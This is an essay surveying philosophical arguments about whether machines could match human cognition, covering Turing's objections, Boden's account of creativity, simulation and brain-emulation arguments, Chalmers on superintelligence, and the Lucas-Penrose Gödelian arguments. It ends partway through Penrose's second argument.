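# Is the gap between human and machine cognition a matter of progress or of principle?

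## What is being asked, and what each side claims

Most people who argue today about whether a machine could match the human mind agree that machines lack some human abilities, but disagree about why. One side sees an *empirical gap*, a difference between humans and present machines that further work could close. The other sees at least one *principled barrier*, a reason why no machine of a stated kind could have a given human ability, however much engineering improves. The abilities said to be out of reach have included consciousness, intuition, meaningful use of language and inventiveness.

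A second dispute usually accompanies this one. Some people expect that if machines mastered what almost every adult can do, such as recognising objects, crossing a cluttered room and thinking through an everyday problem, they would soon become more creative than any human. Others see no reason why skill at ordinary things should bring originality.

### Two questions with independent answers

Two hypothetical neighbours, Anna and Ben, watch a household robot that sees, moves and copes with mishaps as well as an adult does. Anna believes that conscious feeling does something in people that no computation can do, so she thinks no robot will ever grieve or enjoy a joke. She may still expect the robot's successors to compose better music and prove deeper theorems than people within a few years, because feeling is all she denies them. Ben believes that the brain is a physical mechanism and that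 a computer could in principle do whatever it does. He may still think that great art and science take decades of knowledge and taste, and that seeing and moving well brings a robot hardly any closer to them. Anna and Ben could swap their opinions about creativity without contradicting themselves, because whether a machine could in principle do everything a brain does is a separate question from how soon machines will match people in art and science.

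Real authors divide in the same way. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, saw no barrier and hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He did not know whether to begin with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, so he suggested trying both. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, also saw no barrier in principle to a computer that makes subtle jokes, since the brain does not make them by magic, but she advised readers not to expect one soon. The starting point matters because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, have often been easier for machines than tasks easy for people, such as walking.

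### Some terms from computing

Many barrier claims concern digital computers, whose theory goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. A *Turing machine* is an idealised device with a finite list of symbols, a finite list of internal states, a table of rules and an unlimited memory. At each step it reads a symbol, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves along its memory and enters its next state. Turing modelled it on the human computers of his day, clerks who did long calculations in small steps that took hardly any mathematical skill. A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine can solve it. Some problems are not computable. For instance, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every Turing machine described to it, whether that machine would output "Yes" for at least one input.

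A digital computer with enough storage and speed and a suitable program can mimic any machine that moves in steps between definite states. It can run on electronics or on the wheels and cards that Charles Babbage planned for his nineteenth-century Analytical Engine. The definition of "computable" sets no limit on time or memory, so a computable problem may need more of either than anyone will ever have.

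A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, according to the weights, and passes on a result. *Training* adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Turing estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day might write a program for a convincing adult mind in fifty years, so he proposed building a simple "child" program and teaching it instead. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and reason. LLMs run on ordinary digital computers, so any limit on what digital computers can do also applies to LLMs.

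### How much a barrier claim excludes

The sentence "machines will never do X" can exclude four different things:

- any artefact whatever, including things that people might grow, or build on principles still unknown;
- any digital computer, whatever program it runs;
- anything that feasible training can produce, given realistic amounts of time, computing power and data;
- only systems with today's architectures, such as current chatbots.

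Few claims cover every artefact. The theological objection in Turing's paper comes close. On this view, thinking belongs to an immortal soul, and God has given souls only to people. (Turing replied that this seemed to limit God's power.) Claims about digital computers are more common. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that some human capabilities depend on a living, metabolising body, and perhaps on the power of consciousness to cause things, and that systems which only compute can never have them. That argument would not cover an artificial organism with its own metabolism. Nor would it cover a machine with an "oracle", a device Turing imagined in 1939 that supplies answers no Turing machine can work out. The philosopher Hajo Greif discusses such devices in *Invention, Intension and the Limits of Computation* (2020). Scholars disagree about whether an oracle could be part of a real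 machine. If it could, people might build an artificial mind that was not a digital computer.

A claim about training holds that no one could produce a suitable program by training, even if such a program is possible. The obstacle may be the amount of computation required, or it may be the data. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that it is the data. Developers train generative models on finished papers, published code and edited images, which seldom record the abandoned attempts behind them, so on this argument more data of the same kind cannot supply what is missing. The argument does not show that a system which learned from its own attempts would have the same defect. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make a narrower claim about chatbots, attributing their present limits to the lack of a body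 and an apparent lack of awareness. That gives no reason to expect the same limits in a robot.

The broader claims imply the narrower ones. If no artefact can do X, then no digital computer can, and no amount of training on a digital computer will help. The narrower claims do not imply the broader ones, and much confusion comes from assuming that they do. A chatbot's failure on a test is some evidence about chatbots of that design but hardly any about computers in general. A sound proof that a computer could simulate a whole brain would refute the claim about digital computers (and with it the one about all artefacts), but it would leave open whether anyone could train such a system with the money available. A chatbot that did X would refute all four claims.

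Not everyone keeps the meaning of "machine" fixed. Greif complains that some critics define machines as things that can never match human accomplishments, so anything that did match them would no longer count as a machine. No evidence could bear on a barrier set by definition.

### Same output, same process

The parties must also agree on what it takes to "do X", because a machine might give the same answers as a person but reach them in a different way. Greif borrows two terms from logic to make this distinction. A person and a machine are *extensionally equivalent* on a task if they arrive at the same solutions to the same problems (*same output*). They are *intensionally identical* if they also take in the problems and solve them in the same way, in all relevant respects (*same process*). The terms are used in the study of meaning, where "the morning star" and "the evening star" have the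 same extension because they refer to one planet, but different intensions because they present it differently.

Greif thinks it is a mistake to demand an identical process. Nerve cells and electronic circuits work differently, and in a shorter paper, *Invention, Intension and the Extension of the Computational Analogy*, he expects that machines will never meet the demand. He also points out that Turing's original comparison between the clerk and the machine covered only their behaviour and left out what went on inside the clerk. Richardson and colleagues agree that requiring an identical process is too strict, but they don't think matching output is enough. They propose comparing people and machines on seven features of how they work, including trial and revision, returning to a problem over time, and tolerance of uncertainty. They allow each feature to take a different form in a brain and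 in a computer.

Their example of output without process is Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts what people will choose in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet its predictions often still fit people's choices after experimenters remove the instructions or replace them with misleading ones, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean. This may not matter to someone who wants forecasts of human behaviour, but it makes the forecasts poor evidence that the machine thinks as people do.

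### What "more creative" could mean

Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes three ways of doing it. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. *Exploring* works within an accepted style of thinking and finds things the style already allowed, as when a street artist draws a new caricature every day. *Transforming* changes the rules of the style, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé suggested that benzene was a ring, and this opened up a new area of chemistry. Boden concedes that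 no sharp line separates exploring from transforming, since even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before.

The word "new" has two senses as well. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden calls her idea *P-creative*, for "psychological", because it is new to her. Shakespeare's line was, as far as anyone knows, new to the world when he wrote it, which makes it *H-creative*, for "historical". People who point to the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are claiming that machines can be H-creative.

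A machine could be ahead of people in one of these respects and behind in another. In 2009 Boden judged that combining, which comes easiest to people, was the hardest of the three for computers, because no program had an adult's stock of concepts and associations. Her judgement predates LLMs, whose training data contain a great many of these, so it needs to be tested again. Transforming was difficult because, although a program can easily change its own rules at random, somebody has to judge which changes are worth keeping, and in art that was usually a person.

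Boden also distinguishes whether a computer can produce work that looks creative, which she treats as a factual question, from whether it would "really" be creative, which she leaves to philosophy. Much argument at cross purposes starts with confusion between the two. Xie (2025) observes in *Human Creativity and AI* that sceptics tend to judge AI creativity by the programmers and the algorithm, while proponents tend to judge it by the product.

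### Turing's list of objections

Most of today's arguments have earlier versions in Turing's 1950 paper. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He then answered nine objections, four of which still cover most of the debate.

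According to the argument from disabilities, machines can do many things, but no one will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people made such claims because they assumed that all machines would share the limits of the ones they had seen, which were ugly, specialised and very short of memory.

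Lady Lovelace's objection is about creativity. She wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that the evidence available to her did not show that such an engine could never originate anything. He said machines surprised him all the time, because the consequences of a set of instructions are not obvious to the person who writes them.

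The mathematical objection starts from Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. It concludes that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes J. R. Lucas's 1961 version of the objection and argues against it.

According to the argument from informality of behaviour, people are not machines because no rulebook covers everything a person might have to do. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, and then meet a traffic light that shows both. Turing agreed that no complete rulebook exists but rejected the conclusion, because the laws of nature could still govern everything the driver's body does. The informality argument is the forerunner of present-day arguments about tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into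 words.

Of the other five, the argument from consciousness matters most here. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. This standard requires the machine to work by the same process as a person. Turing replied with a standard based on output. If the machine could discuss its sonnet as well as a good student in an oral examination, he doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

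### Positions today

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the most unqualified denial, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches human general intelligence, is impossible. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues that computation alone cannot fully replicate human intelligence, but grants that the outputs of LLMs are often indistinguishable from those of competent people. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) holds that general intelligence depends on several properties, none reducible to the others, and is not a matter of computational architecture alone. Richardson and colleagues argue that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that today's AI agents do some of this and only appear to do the rest.

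Pothos and Widdows reject any difference in kind between human intelligence and that of many animals. Greif treats the limits of people and the limits of machines as separate open questions. Boden believes that AI can model all three forms of creativity, though she doesn't promise that anyone will ever engineer a new Shakespeare. Those furthest from the deniers argue that brains are physical systems, that computers can simulate physical systems, and that a computer could therefore do anything a brain does. The strongest form of their case relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.

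## Arguments that a machine can do whatever a brain does

The argument from simulation is short. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith set it out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* in order to reject it, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes from moment to moment.
3. A universal computer can simulate any such system as closely as anyone likes.
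4. So a universal computer could simulate a human brain.

(It has nothing to do with the better-known argument that people may be living in a computer simulation.)

To reach human abilities, the argument also needs the premise that a close enough simulation of a brain would do what the brain does. This seems a small step for behaviour, because a program that reproduced every process between a question reaching someone's ears and the answer leaving their mouth would give an answer that person might have given. The premise is much more contentious for understanding and consciousness.

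Someone who denies the first two premises probably has to hold that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence that a nonphysical mind affects the brain. Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns the third premise and what follows from it.

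### What Deutsch added to the Church–Turing thesis

In a common wording, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the Church–Turing thesis of the 1930s is that a Turing machine can carry out every *effective* computation, meaning roughly any calculation that a person could do by following rules mechanically. The thesis leaves open whether a physical system, such as a hurricane or a liver, does something that no calculation could reproduce.

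In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) turned the Church–Turing thesis into a claim about nature, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Under this principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if some program makes the computer indistinguishable from the system in any experiment on their inputs and outputs, so that even random results occur with the same probabilities.

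An ordinary Turing machine does not meet this standard in classical physics. A classical pendulum can start from any of a continuous range of angles, but a Turing machine's possible inputs are discrete, though infinite in number, so it can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any system whose quantum description has a finite number of dimensions (roughly, one with a limited number of distinguishable states). He included systems that exchange heat with their surroundings, as all real ones do. His quantum computer can do some things that a Turing machine cannot, such as generate truly random numbers, but it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers.

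This makes the principle compatible with quantum theory but does not prove that nature obeys it. Deutsch wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He saw some support in the theory of black holes, which implies that anything inside a surface of a given area has only finitely many distinguishable states. No single experiment could refute the principle, because nobody could check that infinitely many programs all fail to simulate some object. It resembles the conservation of energy in this respect. Physicists would give up the principle if a theory that contradicted it survived testing.

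Shagrir and Pitowsky (2003), in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, describe a possible device, compatible with general relativity, that computes a function no Turing machine can compute. They argue that it would not refute the original Church-Turing thesis, which is not about physical devices. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* objects that nobody has shown that a finite observer could use such a device to get the answers. It also distinguishes a *bold* thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything any physical system does, from a *modest* one about physical computation that people could use. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, add a third, "super-bold" variant. The simulation argument needs something like the bold thesis, because it treats the brain as a physical process without assuming that it is a computer.

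Landgrebe and Smith first object that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics supports it only in artificial or highly idealised settings. Deutsch would agree that it is a conjecture. The objection is a reason to be less confident in the conclusion, but not a reason to think it false. For that, someone would have to show that the brain in particular depends on a process no computer can approximate. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim this, and say they are not disputing whether a complex system's behaviour is computable once its equations are known. The physicist Roger Penrose does claim it but, as Chalmers points out, he still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers might build a machine that uses the same quantum processes, though it would not be a digital computer.

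### Emulating a brain

Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and that people will be able to emulate it within centuries. To *emulate* a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that such an emulation would be an AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

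Landgrebe and Smith's second objection is that nobody could write such a simulation, even if a computer could run it. To work forward from the laws of physics, a programmer would need an equation for the brain's energy (its *Hamiltonian*, in quantum mechanics) and the brain's starting state. That means describing some 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can make the measurements this would require.

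An emulation may not need them, however, if a coarser description is enough. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give figures for the computation needed to simulate a single neuron in real time. A very simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetical operations a second, and one with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Dividing the cell into many compartments as well multiplies that second figure by a thousand to ten thousand. A human brain has a little under 10¹¹ neurons, so simulating all of them would take between 10¹⁴ and 10²¹ operations a second. The range reflects uncertainty about how much detail matters, and only experiments on brains and on models of them can narrow it.

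A machine also does not have to copy a particular brain. The exact state of a woman's brain would matter for preserving her memories, but a system with human abilities could begin as a generic brain, perhaps an infant's, and learn. Human reproduction already produces intelligent brains without anyone measuring one. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that simulating even a generic brain requires equations that fit it, and that mathematics can supply only partial models of systems so complex. This is their own case for impossibility, and the simulation argument cannot refute it because that argument assumes the equations are available.

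Their third objection is that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the many courses that a brain's history might take, so it would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is a problem for forecasting. A perfect copy of a chess player would soon be playing different games from the original, because the two would meet different opponents, but it would play just as well. A living brain also follows a single course and has no complete model of what will happen to it, yet Landgrebe and Smith hold that it responds suitably to new situations. A simulation that responded as the brain does would share that ability, so the third objection does not defeat the simulation argument.

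### Simulating a mind and duplicating one

The philosopher John Searle was willing to grant that a computer could behave as if it understood language. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room, following an English version of a computer program that told him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to the ones that came in. His replies might convince a Chinese speaker outside that he knew the language, yet he would not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would have nothing he lacked, so it would only simulate understanding, just as a computer model of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He accepted that some machines can understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine. But he thought brains produce minds through particular physical and chemical processes, which running a program does not reproduce.

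Chalmers replies first by setting the issue aside and measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. He also disagrees with Searle directly, and thinks a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would duplicate understanding and consciousness too.

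*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) mentions the possibility that people could replace parts of their brains with artificial ones over time, which offers one way to press this reply. Suppose a Chinese speaker does this, and each new part does exactly the job of the old one. She would go on talking as before and telling her friends that she understood them. Searle would have to hold that her understanding disappeared at some point without her ever remarking on it. He could accept that without contradicting himself, though many people would find it hard to believe.

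The comparison with rain works better for some abilities than for others. Rain is water, so simulated rain is not rain. But a simulated pocket calculator really adds, and a simulated mathematician's proof would be as valid as anyone else's. Searle's distinction therefore does not weaken the simulation argument for abilities that people judge by their product, such as proving theorems and writing tunes. If he is right, it does defeat the argument that a simulation would understand or feel.

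### What evolution shows about difficulty

Chalmers gives a second argument, which relies on evolution rather than simulation. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. This is good evidence that no law of nature prevents matter from being intelligent. It is weaker evidence that building intelligence is manageable, for a reason Shulman and Bostrom explain.

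Small improvements may lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, in which case such brains evolve on most planets with life. Or their evolution may take extraordinary luck and happen on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of those planets. Either way, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it happened, because the other planets have nobody on them to wonder. Because of this *observation selection effect*, people would find that evolution had produced them even if the odds against it had been enormous.

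How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were randomly selected from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If she also accepts the *self-indication assumption*, she treats her existence as evidence for the outcome with more people. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before she learns her room number. The two effects then cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

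The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution of intelligence so heavily that almost no evidence could outweigh it, and some people will distrust the assumption for that reason. With self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved does not change how likely it is that intelligence evolves easily. Settling the question then requires other evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom find two relevant kinds.

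Some of the evidence about how easily intelligence evolves comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Humans could be here to ask the question even if no other lineage had produced clever animals, so the existence of these animals suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly complex mind without freakish luck. But they all inherited a nervous system from a shared ancestor, and its origin could still have been a fluke. Their brains may also work in ways that would not lead to human-level intelligence.

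The timing of human evolution also counts against a long series of lucky accidents. If intelligence required several very unlikely steps in sequence, the chance of completing *n* of them within a time *t* would grow in proportion to *t* raised to the power *n*, so most successes would come near the end of a planet's habitable life. Humans arrived roughly four-fifths of the way through Earth's. With seven such steps, only about 21 per cent of successful planets would have produced intelligence this early (0.8 to the power of 7), and with twenty steps about 1 per cent. On the same model, at most one very unlikely step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. The model does not limit how unlikely any single step was.

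Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not cripple the evolutionary argument. They are more doubtful about acting on it by evolving intelligence inside a computer. Simulating all the nervous systems that have lived over a billion years would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second if the simulation had to finish in one year. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they calculated that another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since natural selection also acts on things like immune systems, but they could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

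### What a neural network can represent

Developers build present-day AI by training neural networks, not by copying a brain or repeating evolution. People who argue that such networks can reach human-level intelligence often cite the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It concerns continuous functions, rules under which a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. One example would be a rule that turns the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into a score for how much the picture resembles a cat. For any such rule, any bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single layer of units between input and output will stay within that margin for every input in the range. The only condition on the units is that their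 response must not be a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition and multiplication.

If human behaviour is a function from what people sense to what they do, then on this reasoning some network could match it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows networks can represent such a function, but point out that it does not show that training on a finite amount of data will ever find the right weights. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a bounded range, while living things face situations that keep changing. They also argue that there may be no stable function to approximate, since a person can answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday.

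One reply to the last point is to count the person's whole past as part of the input. Monday's input then differs from Friday's, so a single function is possible again. But this makes the input so large and varied that no training set could cover more than a small fraction of the possibilities. The network would have to respond well to histories unlike any in its training, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would.

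### Beyond human level

Chalmers argues that if one of these routes leads to human-level AI, two further steps would probably follow within decades. The first is AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second is AI++, a system at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

Whether the first step is easy depends on how people built human-level AI. If they used a learning algorithm, they can improve the algorithm and run it longer. Brain emulation is less promising, because beyond a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers still expects emulation to help, since people could run emulated brains on faster hardware or modify them.

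For the second step Chalmers relies on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than they could, and that machine can design a better one still. Chalmers says the crucial assumption is a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10 per cent but halves each time, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He still finds proportionality plausible, because modest differences in ability, such as that between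 Turing and an average person, seem to make a vast difference to what people design.

Systems could keep getting better at programming without getting much better at solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers leaves open how strongly improvement in one ability is tied to improvement in others.

Chalmers also attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each conclusion. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or an energy shortage. Chalmers thinks that motivational defeaters, such as lack of interest or deliberate prevention, are the most likely. The probability of AI++ therefore depends on how likely defeaters are, as Prinz (2013) observes. An effective worldwide ban on AI research could keep machines behind people indefinitely, even if nothing in principle prevented them from catching up.

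## Arguments from Gödel's theorem

The simulation argument fails if a human brain does something that no digital computer can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that it does. They use the mathematical objection that Turing had tried to answer, which is based on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. If they are right, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a person. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where.

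### What Gödel proved

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, some starting assumptions (*axioms*) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a formal system whose axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Checking a proof doesn't require knowing what the symbols mean, so a computer can do it. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Under the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

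Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system S that contains basic arithmetic, a true sentence that S cannot prove. He began by giving every formula a number. If the symbols of a short formula have the codes 3, 1 and 5, its number might be 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁵, or 75,000. Factorising 75,000 recovers the codes. Proofs get numbers in a similar way.

Because checking a proof is mechanical, "p is the number of a proof of formula n" states a relation between two numbers, like "p is divisible by n". The language of S can therefore express "formula n has no proof in S" as a statement of arithmetic.

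The last step is to make a sentence refer to itself. It starts with the formula "Putting the number x into the gap of formula x gives a sentence with no proof in S", where x marks the gap. If this formula's own number is m, filling its gap with m gives a sentence, G. G means that putting the number m into the gap of formula m gives a sentence with no proof in S. That sentence is G itself, so G is true exactly when S has no proof of G.

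If S proved G, it could also prove by arithmetic that this proof exists. That is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. S can carry out the same reasoning, so it can prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent S cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

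All this applies to computers because, for any formal system, there is an algorithm that lists all its theorems, as Penrose (1990) explains in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*. Conversely, for any algorithm that prints mathematical statements, there is a formal system with those statements as axioms.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

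1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same holds for every machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

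Engineers could add the missing sentence as an axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new Gödel sentence. If they programmed the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, that instruction would itself be a finite rule, and the system that included it would have a Gödel sentence too. Turing had objected that beating one machine in this way does not mean beating all machines at once. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to specify a single machine that matches it, and a critic can then produce that machine's Gödel sentence.

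Lucas's argument supports only a narrow conclusion. He allowed that a machine might reproduce any particular piece of human behaviour and surpass people in nearly every respect, and he admitted that the question it fails on is almost trivial. Even if he were right, computers could be more inventive than people in music, engineering and most of mathematics.

His third step fails. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that as well. The person has an advantage only if they know that the machine is consistent, and often nobody knows this. Suppose, for example, that a machine uses Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic can prove that it is one, so the machine is inconsistent.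 If the conjecture is true, the machine is consistent. So a person who is unsure about Goldbach's conjecture must be equally unsure whether this machine's Gödel sentence is true.

In a commentary on Penrose, the logician George Boolos granted that people can see that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but denied that they can see this of ZF set theory, in which mathematicians can express almost all of mathematics. He told of a distinguished set theorist whose equally distinguished colleague sent him a supposed proof that a favourite extension of ZF was inconsistent. The recipient found the mistake on about page 39. If he could have seen that the system was consistent, he would have known before reading the proof that it was wrong.

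### Whether people are consistent

Lucas knew that his argument needed this premise. He answered that a machine that really models someone's mind is consistent if the person is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem does not limit what it can prove.

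Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes and not settled policy. An inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back. This is a good reason to deny that people resemble a system that proves 0 = 1 and carries on, but it does not show that their mathematical convictions are free of unnoticed contradictions. Gottlob Frege built a theory of sets on principles he found convincing, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction. Lucas conceded that something similar could happen to arithmetic, and said that people would then reject the faulty principles and start again.

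A computer can also correct itself by withdrawing statements. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a computer, because it would correct itself by definite rules. That does not follow, because the theorem in its usual form covers only systems whose theorems an algorithm can list, and there may be no algorithm that lists the statements a self-correcting machine will never withdraw.

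Lucas also argued that people may reasonably affirm their own consistency on informal grounds, since Gödel's theorem rules out only proving a system's consistency from within that system. However, informal grounds justify confidence but not certainty, and a machine could be just as confident without violating the theorem.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a different objection in 1967, that a person may be a consistent machine but unable to find out which one. Gödel's theorem would then only prevent her from both knowing which machine she is and proving that it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that this is unsurprising, because no one can discover by introspection which program her brain runs, if it runs one. A neuroscientist might be able to tell her after examining her brain, but that would be outside information, and there is no contradiction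 in a system proving more when it has extra information.

### Penrose's first argument and Gödel's disjunction

Penrose agreed that Lucas had left this gap. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he tried to close it by considering all mathematicians together. A correct proof that convinces one of them will convince any other who follows it, so if they all use algorithms, they must all in effect use the same one. Mathematicians cannot know that this is the algorithm they use, because if they did, they would accept its Gödel sentence, which the algorithm cannot prove. The algorithm must therefore be so obscure that they could never check its validity. Penrose finds this absurd. He says mathematicians reduce every step of an argument to something simple and obvious, rather than following rules they cannot understand.

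However, a step in a proof can be obvious even if how the brain recognises it is not. A fluent speaker can tell at once that a sentence is grammatical without knowing how her brain does it. Chalmers similarly argues that a computer simulation of a whole brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Some formal system would match the simulation's output, but its rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

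In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded more cautiously that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, which leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm but cannot know that it is sound.

Gödel had drawn a similarly limited conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, he said, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle, or both. Suppose that some consistent machine proves exactly the theorems that people could ever prove. The machine is consistent if and only if a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. The equation therefore has none, but the machine cannot prove this, so people cannot prove it either. Gödel favoured the first alternative but did not think that his theorem established it.

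Penrose (1996), in a reply to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, accepted that such a machine is logically possible but thought it far-fetched, because it would have to deal correctly with mathematics far beyond ZF set theory. That mathematics was of no use to early humans, so natural selection could hardly have produced the machine. He suggested that selection instead favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computable. But a computable ability to learn and reason could also be general enough to reach subjects that never mattered in prehistory, so the evolutionary argument supports a general ability without showing whether it is computable.

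### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that Chalmers finds harder to answer, because it does not require anyone to inspect a system and judge it sound. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. If I add the statement "F captures my reasoning" to F, the larger system, F′, is sound too.
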